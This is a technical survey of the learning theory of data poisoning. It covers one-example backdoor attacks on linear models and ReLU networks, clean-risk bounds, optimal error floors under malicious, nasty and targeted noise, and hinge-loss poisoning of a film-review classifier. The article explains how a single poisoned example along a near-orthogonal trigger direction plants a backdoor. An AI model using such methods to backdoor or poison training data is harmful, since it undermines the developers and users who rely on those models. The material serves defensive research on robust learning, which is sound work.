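The backdoor theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes a fixed poisoned share, so a dataset fifty times larger contains fifty times as many poisoned examples. If an attacker can plant only one example, the poisoned share is 1/n, which shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues leave this case open and conjecture that the answer depends partly on the learner. They mention learners that take a vote among the nearest training examples. If ten neighbours vote, a single poisoned example has at most one of the ten votes.

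Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues study this case in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (first posted August 2025, revised 2026). Their attacker adds one example to n clean ones without seeing any of them. The attacker knows only general facts, such as the size of the dataset, a limit on how large clean inputs can be, and how the learner trains. Peinemann and colleagues prove that this is enough to plant a working backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network. They also bound the clean risk, using a separate argument.

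### The factor for one example

Their clean bound is the familiar one with ρ = 1/n:

S_P(f) ≤ S_M(f) / (1−1/n).

The statistical risks S_P and S_M are the model's average distance from the best possible predictor on clean data and on the mixture, respectively. The bound holds for classifiers and for regression models, which predict a number. For k poisoned examples, the factor is 1/(1−k/n).

With n = 1,000, the factor for one poisoned example is 1.001, and with n = 50,000 it is 1.00002. A model with a mixture risk of 0.05 therefore has a clean risk of at most 0.05005 with the smaller dataset and 0.050001 with the larger. The factor depends only on the ratio k/n, so fifty poisoned examples among 50,000 give the same factor as one among 1,000.

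### Why there is no overlap term

Wang and colleagues' bound has a second term for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. The proof in the appendix shows why the new bound has no such term.

The argument again starts by replacing the clean target b_P with the mixture's target b_M. The added error is again a constant times the average gap between the two targets over clean inputs, raised to the power α. But here every poisoned example is the input x_p with label 1, so Q puts all its probability on that one point. At every other input, all examples are clean, so the two targets agree.

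At x_p, the two probabilities can differ by as much as 1. If the clean inputs have a density, the chance that one of them lands exactly on x_p is zero, so any example found there is the poisoned one and b_M(x_p) = 1. An average over clean inputs also gives no weight to a single point, so the average gap is zero and the overlap term disappears.

The rest of the proof is one line of arithmetic. Since the targets agree wherever clean inputs fall,

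S_M(f) = (1−1/n) S_P(f) + (1/n) × (the model's average loss at x_p).

Dropping the last term and dividing by 1−1/n gives the bound. The derivation doesn't depend on the training method, so the bound also holds for a model with random weights.

### When clean data can land on the poisoned point

Much real data has no density. Word counts and ticked boxes take only a few values, so many clean examples can be identical. For example, a spam filter that counts fifty chosen words represents every message containing none of them as the same row of fifty zeros.

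Suppose that a share a of clean inputs equals x_p exactly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an example found there is poisoned is

ρ / [(1−ρ)a + ρ],

and the average gap between the targets is at most a times this chance. That product never exceeds a, and it never exceeds ρ either. With ρ = 1/n, the clean bound therefore survives with an extra term of at most C × (the smaller of a and 1/n)^α, where C and α describe the loss, as in the previous section.

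The 2025 version of the paper did include an overlap term, but for classifiers it used a/n when it should have used the smaller of a and 1/n. Its proof mixes the clean and poisoned labels at x_p in the proportions 1−1/n and 1/n. Those are the proportions in the whole mixture, but at x_p itself the poisoned example can easily outweigh the clean ones. The table compares the two calculations for n = 1,000, when clean examples at x_p always have label 0.

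| Share of clean inputs at x_p | Chance that an example there is poisoned | Average gap between targets | Estimate in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 0.00009 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.00050 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 0.00091 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.00099 | 0.0001 |

The old estimate is up to about a thousand times too low, but the corrected gap is still tiny. Under absolute loss, an unlucky collision adds at most 0.001 to the bound for n = 1,000 and 0.00002 for n = 50,000. The revised proof uses the same wrong proportions, but this doesn't affect the result because it multiplies them by a probability of zero. The best classifier for the mixture changes its answer at x_p only if the poisoned example has more weight than the clean ones there, which requires a < 1/(n−1).

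### A single expected example is often missing

The backdoor proof and the risk bound assume slightly different training sets. The training set in the backdoor proof always contains the poisoned example. The risk bound assumes n independent draws from the mixture, each poisoned with probability 1/n, so about 37% of these training sets contain no poisoned examples.

Peinemann and colleagues point this out in the 2025 version and suggest raising the rate to k/n for a small k. The probability of drawing at least one poisoned example is then 1 − (1−k/n)^n, which is about 1 − e^(−k) for large n.

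| Expected number of poisoned examples, k | Probability of at least one | Clean factor, n = 1,000 | Clean factor, n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.0010 | 1.00002 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 1.0020 | 1.00004 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 1.0030 | 1.00006 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.0050 | 1.00010 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 1.0101 | 1.00020 |

The clean inequality holds for each trained model separately, so it still holds when the training set happens to contain no poisoned example. But a problem arises if the value of S_M comes from standard learning theory, which averages over training sets drawn independently from the mixture. For k = 1, that average includes the 37% of sets that have no poison, and the average over the other 63% could be up to 1/0.632, or 1.58, times as large. This correction is far larger than a factor of 1.001. At k = 5 it is only 1.007, so the difference between the two settings nearly disappears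 once a handful of poisoned examples are expected.

### The risk on the right-hand side

The bound compares the poisoned model's risk on clean data with the same model's risk on the mixture. It does not compare the poisoned model with the one that clean data would have produced, which is the comparison a developer would want. If the poison ruins training, both risks rise.

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that an attacker who knows the whole dataset can make any target model the optimum of a linear or logistic regression by adding one example. Each training example pulls the parameters in some direction, and training ends where the pulls cancel. The attacker works out the combined pull of the clean examples at the target model and adds an example that cancels it. Suppose the target model has a clean risk of 0.4 and n is 1,000. By the identity above, its mixture risk is at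 least 0.3996. The bound of Peinemann and colleagues still holds for this model but offers no protection against the attack.

The attack needs inputs of unlimited size, and Hoang notes that a single example can't carry it out when inputs have a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. A trainer can also limit the size of each example's gradient, or replace the average gradient with a median, which extreme values barely change. With enough parameters, even these defences fail against a larger group of poisoned examples. Hoang proves that with H honest and P poisoned examples, and honest inputs that point equally in all directions, the attacker can make training stall at any chosen model once there are at least 169H²/P² parameters. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, that is 1.69 million parameters, although the proof's other conditions then require about 150 billion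 honest examples.

The guarantee from the first section applies to a learner that truly minimises the error rate. With one poisoned example for every n−1 clean ones, the learner's error rate is at most 1/(n−1) above the best in its class, apart from sampling error. This is about 0.1 percentage points for n = 1,000 and 0.002 points for n = 50,000.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) defines "prediction stability" to mean that, on most test inputs, the prediction stays the same even if an adversary who knows the input replaces a limited share of the training set. Some learners can certify this by reporting, with each prediction, a number of replacements that is guaranteed not to change it. A clean factor close to 1 doesn't imply prediction stability, because two models can have the same risk and disagree on many inputs.

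### Why the backdoor needs its own proof

The argument also works in the other direction, bounding the risk on the poisoned component by n times the mixture risk. With n = 50,000 and a mixture risk of 0.01, the bound is 500, but the risk can't exceed 1 under absolute loss. The bound is informative only if the mixture risk is below 0.00002. Peinemann and colleagues call such bounds impractical for a single poisoned example, and they say the same of the bound in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, which also scales like 1/ρ.

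In their setting, even a small value would not be enough to show that a backdoor works. Q contains only the point x_p, so a low risk on Q means only that the model has learned the poisoned example. A backdoor has to work on ordinary inputs with the trigger added, and Q contains none of these.

They therefore use a geometric argument to prove that the backdoor works. In a space with many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one. The cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.018 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values. Even the largest of 50,000 such cosines is usually no more than about 0.08. Flynn and colleagues use the same property to justify treating triggers as unrelated to the difference between classes.

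Clean examples therefore pull the model only weakly along a random direction, and a strong enough poisoned example placed in that direction outweighs all of them. A model that has not learned the poisoned example can't be the optimum, because the pull toward learning it is still unbalanced. Once the model responds to the direction, adding enough of it to any input produces the attacker's answer. Peinemann and colleagues show that in neural networks the near-right angles persist from layer to layer if the layers are wide enough.

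This proof covers every clean input, with high probability over the choice of direction, and depends on the size of the dataset but not on the mixing weight. In the worst case, the poisoned example has to be larger when there are more clean examples to outweigh, so the attacker needs only one example but has to make it more unusual. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave open whether an outlier filter would catch it.

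### When the clean and poisoned models agree exactly

A much stronger result about clean performance holds for linear models. If the poisoned example lies in a direction u along which every clean input has a component of exactly zero, the optimal poisoned model and the optimal clean model give identical outputs on every clean input.

The model is a list of weights w, and its output for an input x is the product w·x. Training minimises

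½‖w‖² + c × (the sum of the losses on all examples),

where the first term discourages large weights and c sets the balance between the two.

The vector w is the sum of a part along u and a remainder perpendicular to u. The clean outputs depend only on the remainder, and the poisoned example's output depends only on the part along u. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖w‖² is the sum of the two squared lengths. The objective therefore separates into two problems that share no variables.

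The remainder solves the clean training problem. In clean training, any weight along u would add to ‖w‖² without changing any prediction, so the optimal clean model has none. The poisoned model is therefore the clean model plus a weight along u, which affects predictions only for inputs with a component in that direction. Peinemann and colleagues prove this for the hinge loss and squared error, and the 2025 version extends the hinge-loss result to software that solves the problem in its equivalent "dual" form.

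No factor of n appears, and the same separation works for any number of poisoned examples along u, as long as all the clean ones remain in the training set. Here the mixing weight has no effect on clean performance. This depends on the objective summing the losses. If it averaged them, extra examples would slightly reduce the weight of each clean one relative to the ½‖w‖² term.

The theorem also assumes a model without an intercept, the constant that many linear models add to every output. The poisoned example would also affect an intercept, so the two problems would no longer separate exactly.

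In the 2025 version, the researchers checked the result by adding a column of zeros to each clean dataset and placing the poison in that column. They compared the two models on 100 random test inputs, to two decimal places, and found no difference in any setting.

If clean data vary slightly along u, the agreement is only approximate. Flynn and colleagues prove a related limit for a fixed poisoned share. With unlimited data and a loss that shrinks toward zero for well-classified examples, such as the logistic loss, the poisoned linear model approaches the one learned from the clean part alone as the training trigger grows stronger.

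### Seven datasets

The 2026 version reports experiments on seven datasets. Five are for classification: spam (Spambase), phishing websites (Phishing), types of forest cover (Covertype), handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The other two are for regression and involve predicting the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings (Parkinsons) and the age of abalone from their measurements (Abalone). Peinemann and colleagues report that one poisoned example reached 100% attack success at much smaller sizes than the worst-case theory requires, with no observable loss of clean performance.

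The 2025 version gives figures for linear models, averaged over five random splits of the data into training and test halves. The poison lay in the direction in which the clean data varied least.

| Dataset | Measure on clean test data | Trivial baseline | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | Mean squared error | 0.202 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| Spambase | Accuracy | 60.00% | 82.89% | 81.81% |
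| Phishing | Accuracy | 56.44% | 92.47% | 92.37% |

The baseline always predicts the average value or the most common label. The clean models assigned the attacker's label to 18% of inputs with the trigger for Spambase and almost none for Phishing, while the poisoned models assigned it to all of them.

The change for Parkinsons is smaller than the variation between splits, and for Phishing it is a tenth of a percentage point. The drop of 1.08 points for Spambase is harder to dismiss. The dataset has 4,601 messages, so the drop amounts to about 25 extra mistakes on 2,300 test messages. If a learner minimised the error rate, one poisoned example among 2,300 could raise that rate by only about 0.04 points, apart from sampling error. That limit does not apply to the linear classifier, which minimises the hinge loss. Randomness in the training software may also account for part of the drop, since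 the researchers removed it only for the zero-column check.

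## The smallest error any learner can guarantee

The linear classifier that lost a percentage point on Spambase does not minimise its error rate, so a better learner might have lost less. How much less depends on the smallest error that any learner can guarantee, even with unlimited data and computing time. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced this problem in 1985, but the exact answers for the best-known adversaries date only from April 2026. They depend on how much freedom the adversary has and whether the learner may use randomness in its answers.

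### Malicious noise

The malicious noise described in the first section is Valiant's model, which Kearns and Li studied in detail in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. The adversary writes a share ρ of the examples, chosen by coin tosses. It has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of clean inputs and the learner's internal state. Clean labels always follow some rule in a known class, so without poison a learner could get its error arbitrarily close to zero.

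The ρ/(1−ρ) guarantee for a learner that minimises training error still holds against this adversary, because the clean examples are still a random sample of P. Since a perfect rule exists, the guarantee now limits the total error rate, not just the excess error. Kearns and Li's looser analysis of such learners required ρ to be below a quarter of the target error.

### Two worlds that look the same

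Kearns and Li also proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ρ/(1−ρ), however much data or computing time it has. Their proof uses four inputs because they draw positive and negative examples separately, but two are enough to show how the argument works.

Suppose that input A is common and always has label 0. Input B is rare, with a clean probability of ρ/(1−ρ), and its label is either always 1 or always 0. The learner has to find out which. The adversary spends every bad example on B, with the wrong label. As in the label-reversing attack of the first section, correct and wrong examples of B then have equal weight in the training data. At ρ = 0.1, B makes up 11.1% of clean inputs, and the training data look like this:

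| Training example | Share if B's true label is 1 | Share if B's true label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A with label 0 | 80% | 80% |
| B with label 1 | 10% (clean) | 10% (poisoned) |
| B with label 0 | 10% (poisoned) | 10% (clean) |

The two columns are identical, so even a billion examples give the learner no information about B's label. A deterministic rule must give B one of the two labels, and in one of the two worlds that makes it wrong on 11.1% of clean inputs. An adversary who controls a larger share of the data than this attack needs can make the rest of its examples honest.

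Getting close to the minimum error also takes a lot of data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999) proved in *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* that if the noise rate ρ is a margin Δ below the highest rate that a target error ε permits, any learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the standard measure of how complex a class of rules is. It equals the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For a target error of 12% with ρ = 0.1, the margin is about 0.007, and the formula gives roughly 2,350 + 140d examples. Halving the margin quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

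### Tossing a coin

The learner in the example can do better by tossing a fair coin each time B appears. It is then wrong on B half the time in either world, so its error is 5.6%. No other strategy has a lower worst-case error, because a learner that answers 1 with probability q is wrong on B with probability 1−q in one world and q in the other, and the larger of these is at least one half.

Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for rules that answer at random, but this limit can't, since the coin already beats it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no randomised rule can guarantee an error below half of ρ/(1−ρ). They could reach that value only with a training set larger than the number of possible inputs, which lets the learner memorise everything. With a realistic amount of data they reached six-sevenths of ρ/(1−ρ), or 9.5% at ρ = 0.1, and asked whether anyone could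 close the gap between the two.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closed the gap with a learner that reaches an error of half of ρ/(1−ρ), plus any small ε, using on the order of d/ε² examples.

Randomness matters less in practice than this history suggests. Deterministic rules do badly in the example only because all of B's probability is on one input. If it were spread over thousands of different inputs, a deterministic rule could label half of them 1 and half 0 and have the same error as the coin toss. Blanc proves that whenever no single input carries much probability, a randomised rule can be turned into a deterministic one with almost the same error. The lower floor is therefore probably the relevant one for photographs and long documents, which rarely repeat exactly, while the higher one may apply to a form with a few ticked boxes.

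### How the optimal learner works

Blanc's learner looks for a randomised rule h that meets a condition for every candidate rule c in the class:

(expected errors of h on the training examples that c gets right) ≤ ½ × (number of training examples that c gets wrong).

The condition applies to every candidate, including the correct one, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is correct. The correct rule gets every clean example right, so it gets at most the k bad ones wrong. So h makes at most k/2 expected errors on the n−k clean examples, an error rate of at most k/(2(n−k)).

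It isn't obvious that a single h can satisfy every candidate at once. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it is enough to find a suitable h when the candidate is drawn at random with known weights. Suppose that at some input, candidates with a total weight of p answer 1, and h answers 1 with probability q. For a training example there with label 1, the condition holds on average if

(1−q)p ≤ (1−p)/2,

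and for one with label 0 if

q(1−p) ≤ p/2.

Some q always satisfies both, because p/(1−p) and its reciprocal add to at least 2. When the candidates split evenly, q must be exactly one half, as in the coin example. When two-thirds of the weight is on 1, q must be at least three-quarters, so h must favour the majority more strongly than the candidates do.

Blanc's learner produces this lean by taking small votes. With probability 16/19, it draws seven candidates and takes their majority answer. Otherwise, it uses a single candidate. When two-thirds of the weight is on 1, the learner answers 1 about 80% of the time. Some vote of this kind is necessary, because Blanc also proves that a plain random mixture of rules from the class can't reach the optimum.

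The learner must still find the weights. It starts with one rule, searches for the candidate whose condition the current h violates most, shifts some weight to it and repeats. Each search is an ordinary error-minimisation problem in which examples that h gets wrong count up to three times as much as the others. About 1/ε rounds are enough. If a developer can already minimise training error for a class of rules, the optimal learner needs only a moderate number of extra runs.

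### Nasty noise

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the nasty adversary, who sees all the examples before choosing which to overwrite. Overwriting an example does about twice the damage of adding one, so the rare input B can now have a clean probability of 2ρ. The adversary relabels half of B's copies, which again leaves the learner with an even split of labels, and a deterministic rule risks an error of 2ρ. A learner that minimises training error achieves 2ρ, so this is the smallest error a deterministic rule can guarantee.

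In this example, tossing a coin lowers the error to ρ. For two decades nobody knew whether a randomised learner could achieve ρ in general. Blanc's answer is that it depends on the information the learner has about the inputs.

If the learner knows nothing about the distribution of the examples, the optimal error is 3ρ/2. The learner that is optimal for malicious noise achieves this without modification. It makes at most k/2 expected errors on the clean examples that survive. It might also misclassify all of the up to k clean examples that the adversary deleted, since it never saw them, which brings the total to at most 3k/2 expected errors on the original n clean examples.

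Blanc's matching lower bound relies on those deletions. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and there are 1,003 possible inputs whose labels are unrelated. The adversary arranges the training data as follows.

| Input | Share of clean inputs | Share of training data | Labels in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 ordinary inputs | 0.08% each | 0.08% each | All correct |
| One hidden input | 10% | 0.08% | All wrong |
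| One contested input | 9.92% | 19.84% | Half correct, half wrong |

The adversary has deleted the hidden input's correct examples and left a few wrong ones, so that this input looks exactly like the ordinary ones. It uses the rest of its budget on the contested input. The learner can guess at random on the contested input, but it can't tell which of the 1,002 consistently labelled inputs has the false label, so its best choice is to trust them all. Its error is then the full 10% from the hidden input plus half of 9.92% from the contested one, or 14.96% in total. The construction needs a class with a high VC dimension because the hidden input must be one of many that look alike.

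### What a clean sample of inputs is worth

A learner that knows how often each input should occur would notice that one of them has almost vanished from the training data. The few remaining labels for it might be right or wrong, so the learner tosses a coin for that input as well, and its error falls to half of 19.92%, or 9.96%. Blanc proves that a learner can achieve ρ in general when it knows the input distribution. A trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs is enough to replace a full description of the distribution.

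The method estimates, for each candidate rule c, how many examples the adversary must have altered if c is correct. Contradictory labels are one sign of tampering, and a region of inputs with too many examples is another. Blanc combines them by taking the largest value, over a collection of simple regions F, of

(share of training examples that c gets wrong or that lie in F) − (clean share of F).

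If c is correct, the original sample contained no examples that c gets wrong and roughly the proper share of examples in F, so only alterations can have produced the surplus. The estimate for the correct rule is therefore at most about ρ. Blanc then shows that a single randomised rule has an error against every candidate no larger than that candidate's estimate, so its error against the correct rule is at most about ρ.

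The value ρ is also optimal if the adversary may change labels but not inputs. The table gives the values for all these settings.

| Adversary | Best deterministic rule | At ρ = 0.1 | Best randomised rule | At ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | ρ/(1−ρ) | 11.1% | ½ρ/(1−ρ) | 5.6% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2ρ | 20% | 3ρ/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2ρ | 20% | ρ | 10% |
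| Nasty, labels only | 2ρ | 20% | ρ | 10% |

When nasty noise affects a tenth of the training data, a developer who has a clean unlabelled sample can easily lower the guaranteed error by five percentage points. But a learner tuned to one row of the table can be suboptimal in another. Blanc proves that no single algorithm is optimal for both malicious noise and label changes, although plain error minimisation is the best deterministic method in every row.

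All these values assume the data distribution most favorable to the adversary. Error can be much lower on ordinary data, as with the digit classifier that stayed accurate on clean images with half its training data poisoned.

### Reaching the floor in reasonable time

Blanc's method for a known input distribution searches mixtures of majority votes for one that satisfies every candidate. Nobody knew how to do this search quickly, even with a fast way to minimise training error, until Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues solved the problem in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (September 2026).

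The algorithm replaces the single search with many rounds of reweighting. In each round it takes a weighted majority vote of the candidate rules. It then scores each candidate by how far the vote's error against that candidate exceeds the candidate's tampering estimate, and shifts weight towards candidates with high scores. One of Blanc's lemmas guarantees that the weighted average score in every round is at most ε. Standard methods for updating the weights also guarantee that, over many rounds, no single candidate's average score is much higher than the average under the algorithm's weights. The correct rule is one of the candidates, although the algorithm never learns which. The votes' average error against it is therefore at most ρ plus a small remainder, and a rule that picks a round at random and uses its vote has this average as its expected error.

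This takes polynomial time if the learner has a subroutine that minimises training error. That task is NP-hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers, so Klivans and colleagues also give algorithms that don't need the subroutine, for rules that low-degree polynomials approximate well. For a linear classifier on Gaussian inputs with D features, the running time grows like D raised to a power of about 1/ε². If ε is 0.1, that power is around 100 before constants and logarithms, so for now the result only shows what is possible in principle.

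Limits on computing time also affect how much worse nasty noise is than malicious noise. Without such limits, a learner can reduce its error to a small multiple of ρ against either adversary. In late 2025, Blanc and colleagues showed how to convert any efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise into an efficient one with error of about τ(1−ρ) + ρ under nasty noise when the input distribution is unknown. If τ is half of ρ/(1−ρ), the converted learner's error is about 3ρ/2, so Blanc's later lower bound shows that nobody can improve this conversion.

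When the distribution is known, the opposite holds. Assuming that standard cryptography is secure, Blanc and colleagues construct, for any number r, a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately at some rate of malicious noise, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The classes are artificial, built from pseudorandom functions and error-correcting codes, and I would not use them to predict how image or text classifiers behave.

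For many natural learners, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is only a factor of two. The output of these learners doesn't change when the same input is added twice with opposite labels. Minimising training error has this property, because every rule gets exactly one of the two examples wrong. A malicious adversary can't delete a clean example, but against such a learner they can cancel it by adding a copy with the opposite label. Overwriting one example therefore has the same effect as adding two, the cancelling copy and the replacement. Blanc and colleagues prove that an efficient learner of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate ρ can be turned into an efficient learner that withstands nasty noise at any rate below ρ/2.

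### An adversary who knows the test input

So far the adversary has had to damage the model's average performance, but some attackers care about a single case. A loan applicant, for example, may want the bank's model to approve one application. In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary sees the training set and the test input, then replaces up to a share ρ of the training examples. The error is the probability that the adversary can make the learner get a random test input wrong.

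*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* shows that, when a perfect rule exists, the best achievable error is proportional to dρ, where d is again the VC dimension. The earlier lower bounds did not depend on the complexity of the class, which affected only how much data the learner needed.

The extra factor arises because the adversary can use the whole budget against whichever input is tested. Suppose ρ is 0.1% and fifty rare inputs, with unrelated labels, each have a clean probability of just under 0.1%. An adversary who doesn't know the test input can erase only one of the fifty from the training data. An adversary who knows the test input is one of the fifty erases that one, and the learner has to guess its label. The fifty inputs make up almost 5% of test cases, so the learner's error is about 2.5%. The error is at most 0.2% for a deterministic learner facing an untargeted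 nasty adversary with the same budget.

A learner can match this rate, up to a constant factor, by splitting the training set into about 7ρn blocks, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. The adversary can alter at most ρn blocks, or a seventh of the total. The vote can therefore be wrong only on inputs where at least 5/14 of all the models are wrong despite being trained on unaltered blocks. Each block holds about 1/(7ρ) examples, which is enough to train a model with an error proportional to dρ, so the probability of such an input is also at most proportional to dρ.

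This guarantee is of little use for a large neural network, because the VC dimension d grows with the number of parameters. If d is a million, dρ reaches 1, the largest possible error, when one training example in a million is poisoned. The guarantee is more useful for simple classes, though the learner may have to output a rule more complicated than any in the class. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, a majority vote of linear rules achieves an error of order dρ, while the best known guarantee for a learner that must output a single linear rule is of order d³ρ.

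### When no rule is perfect

Real labels rarely follow any fixed rule, and a targeted adversary can exploit the uncertainty. In the simplest case, the learner sees n coin tosses and has to predict one more. The adversary knows how that toss will land and may change a share ρ of the others.

Suppose the coin is fair, n is a million, and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 500, so it is almost always within 1,500 of half a million. The adversary can nearly always push the majority to the wrong side by changing 1,500 tosses, or 0.15% of the data, which raises the learner's error from 50% to almost 100%. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that every deterministic learner has a weakness of this kind, and that a targeted adversary with a small budget can force its error to at least double that of the best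 rule.

A randomised learner can limit the effect of poisoned data by changing its prediction gradually. Suppose its probability of predicting heads rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the observed share of heads goes from 44.5% to 55.5%. The same 1,500 changes move that share by 0.15 points and the probability by only about 1.4 points, so the error on a fair coin is 51.4%. The gradual rise also adds some error, because the learner sometimes predicts the less likely side of a slightly biased coin. Even so, its error for any coin is less than three points above the best possible.

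The width of the ramp balances these two sources of error. A wider ramp predicts the less likely side of a biased coin more often, and a narrower one lets a shift in the data change its predictions more. Both errors are proportional to √ρ when the width is. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that no learner can guarantee an error of a smaller order than √ρ. Any useful learner must go from mostly predicting tails to mostly predicting heads as the share of heads rises from about √ρ below one half to about √ρ above it, so somewhere in that range a shift of size ρ must change its probability of predicting heads by about √ρ.

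For a class with VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues show that the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee, relative to the best rule in the class, is of order √(dρ), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises, so the probabilities change gradually as training examples are altered. They also prove that a suitably designed learner keeps its guarantee even when the adversary can see the random numbers. The data distribution is fixed before those numbers are drawn, so it cannot be chosen to exploit them, as it can against a deterministic learner.

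When no perfect rule exists, the square root makes the effect of a small share much larger. At dρ = 0.0001, the excess error is then of order 1%, compared with an error of order 0.01% when a perfect rule exists.

### More data helps only if the poison doesn't grow with it

None of these floors depends on n. In the two-world example, the training distributions are identical, so extra data only helps the learner estimate the same even split more precisely. The voting learner has a similar limit. If ρ stays fixed, a larger dataset gives it more blocks but not bigger ones, because the adversary's budget grows too, and each model remains as inaccurate as before. Chornomaz and colleagues show that the hard distribution doesn't have to change with the size of the dataset. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the excess stays at order √(dρ) for infinitely many sample sizes.

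If the adversary can place only a fixed number k of examples, then ρ = k/n and every error floor falls towards zero as the dataset size n grows. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* had already proved that error under targeted attack can approach zero only if the poisoned share does too.

How fast the error falls depends on whether the attack is targeted. When some rule in the class is perfect, learning from n clean examples leaves an error of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If k of the examples are poisoned in an untargeted malicious attack, the error rises by about k/(2n), so a hundred bad examples hardly matter when d is in the thousands. Under a targeted attack, where the adversary knows the test input, the error is of order dk/n, which is what a learner would get from n/k clean examples. When no rule is perfect, the error is of order √(dk/n),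 which again matches learning from n/k clean examples. A targeted attack that poisons a hundred examples in a million therefore leaves a guarantee about as good as ten thousand clean examples would give.

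## A sentiment classifier: when a small share does large damage

The error floors above apply to the best possible learner. Developers usually choose learners that train quickly, and these can do far worse. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang attacked a linear classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. They added three poisoned reviews for every hundred genuine ones. The classifier's error on clean test reviews rose from 12% to 23%, even though a filter removed suspicious examples before training.

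"3% added" means that the poison equals 3% of the clean data, so the mixing weight is ρ = 0.03/1.03, or 2.91%, and ρ/(1−ρ) is exactly 3%. Apart from sampling error, a learner that minimised its error rate would therefore end up within three percentage points of the best clean classifier, with an error of 15% or below. This classifier does not violate the guarantee, because it minimises the hinge loss, which has no upper limit, rather than its error rate.

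### A loss with no ceiling

A linear classifier gives each input a score s, positive for one class and negative for the other. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − ys).

The hinge loss is zero when the score is at least 1 in the right direction. It is 1 for a score of zero, 10 for a score of 9 in the wrong direction, and 100 for a score of 99 in the wrong direction. The error rate counts each of the last two as one mistake. Minimising hinge loss may therefore lead to many small mistakes on clean reviews in order to avoid a few very large losses on poisoned ones.

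The three-step chain from the first section still works if something else limits the loss. Write L_P and L_M for the average hinge loss on clean data and on the mixture. Let f be the classifier with the lowest L_M and g the one with the lowest L_P, and suppose that g loses at most B on any poisoned example. Then

(1−ρ) L_P(f) ≤ L_M(f) ≤ L_M(g) ≤ (1−ρ) L_P(g) + ρB,

and dividing by 1−ρ gives

L_P(f) ≤ L_P(g) + Bρ/(1−ρ).

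| Largest poison loss B | Extra clean loss allowed with 3% added | Poisoned examples per million that keep the extra loss within 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4,975 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 499 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 99 |

Every wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate never exceeds the average hinge loss. With B = 10, the bound is well above the 11-percentage-point increase in error that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang measured.

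Even B = 1 would not restore the three-point limit on errors. The bound starts from g's clean hinge loss, which is usually higher than g's error rate because correct answers with scores below 1 also add to the loss. If g misclassified 12% of reviews and had an average hinge loss of 0.30, the bound with B = 1 would allow a clean loss of 0.33, and so an error rate of up to 33%.

B also refers to the loss of the clean classifier g, which the defender does not have. The poisoned classifier f may fit the poison well, so a defender who trains on all the data and then deletes the examples that f fits worst has not necessarily limited B.

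### Thirty points against a thousand

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a one-dimensional example in which a few bad points reverse a classifier completely. With 3% added poison, the example has 1,000 clean points, half at 0.02 with label +1 and half at −0.02 with label −1. The attacker adds 30 points much further out, half at 1 with label −1 and half at −1 with label +1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight w to get its score.

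| Weight w | Total loss on clean points | Total loss on poisoned points | Sum | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1,530 | 1,530 | 0% |
| 1 | 980 | 60 | 1,040 | 0% |
| −1 | 1,020 | 0 | 1,020 | 100% |

The sum is lowest at w = −1, where it equals 1,020 and the classifier gets every clean point wrong. A learner that minimized the number of errors would choose a positive weight and make only the 30 mistakes on the poisoned points.

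The reversal happens whenever the clean points are less than ρ/(1−ρ) times as far from the boundary as the poisoned points, which here means closer than 0.03. If the clean points are at 0.2 instead, the best weight is 5 and the classifier labels them all correctly.

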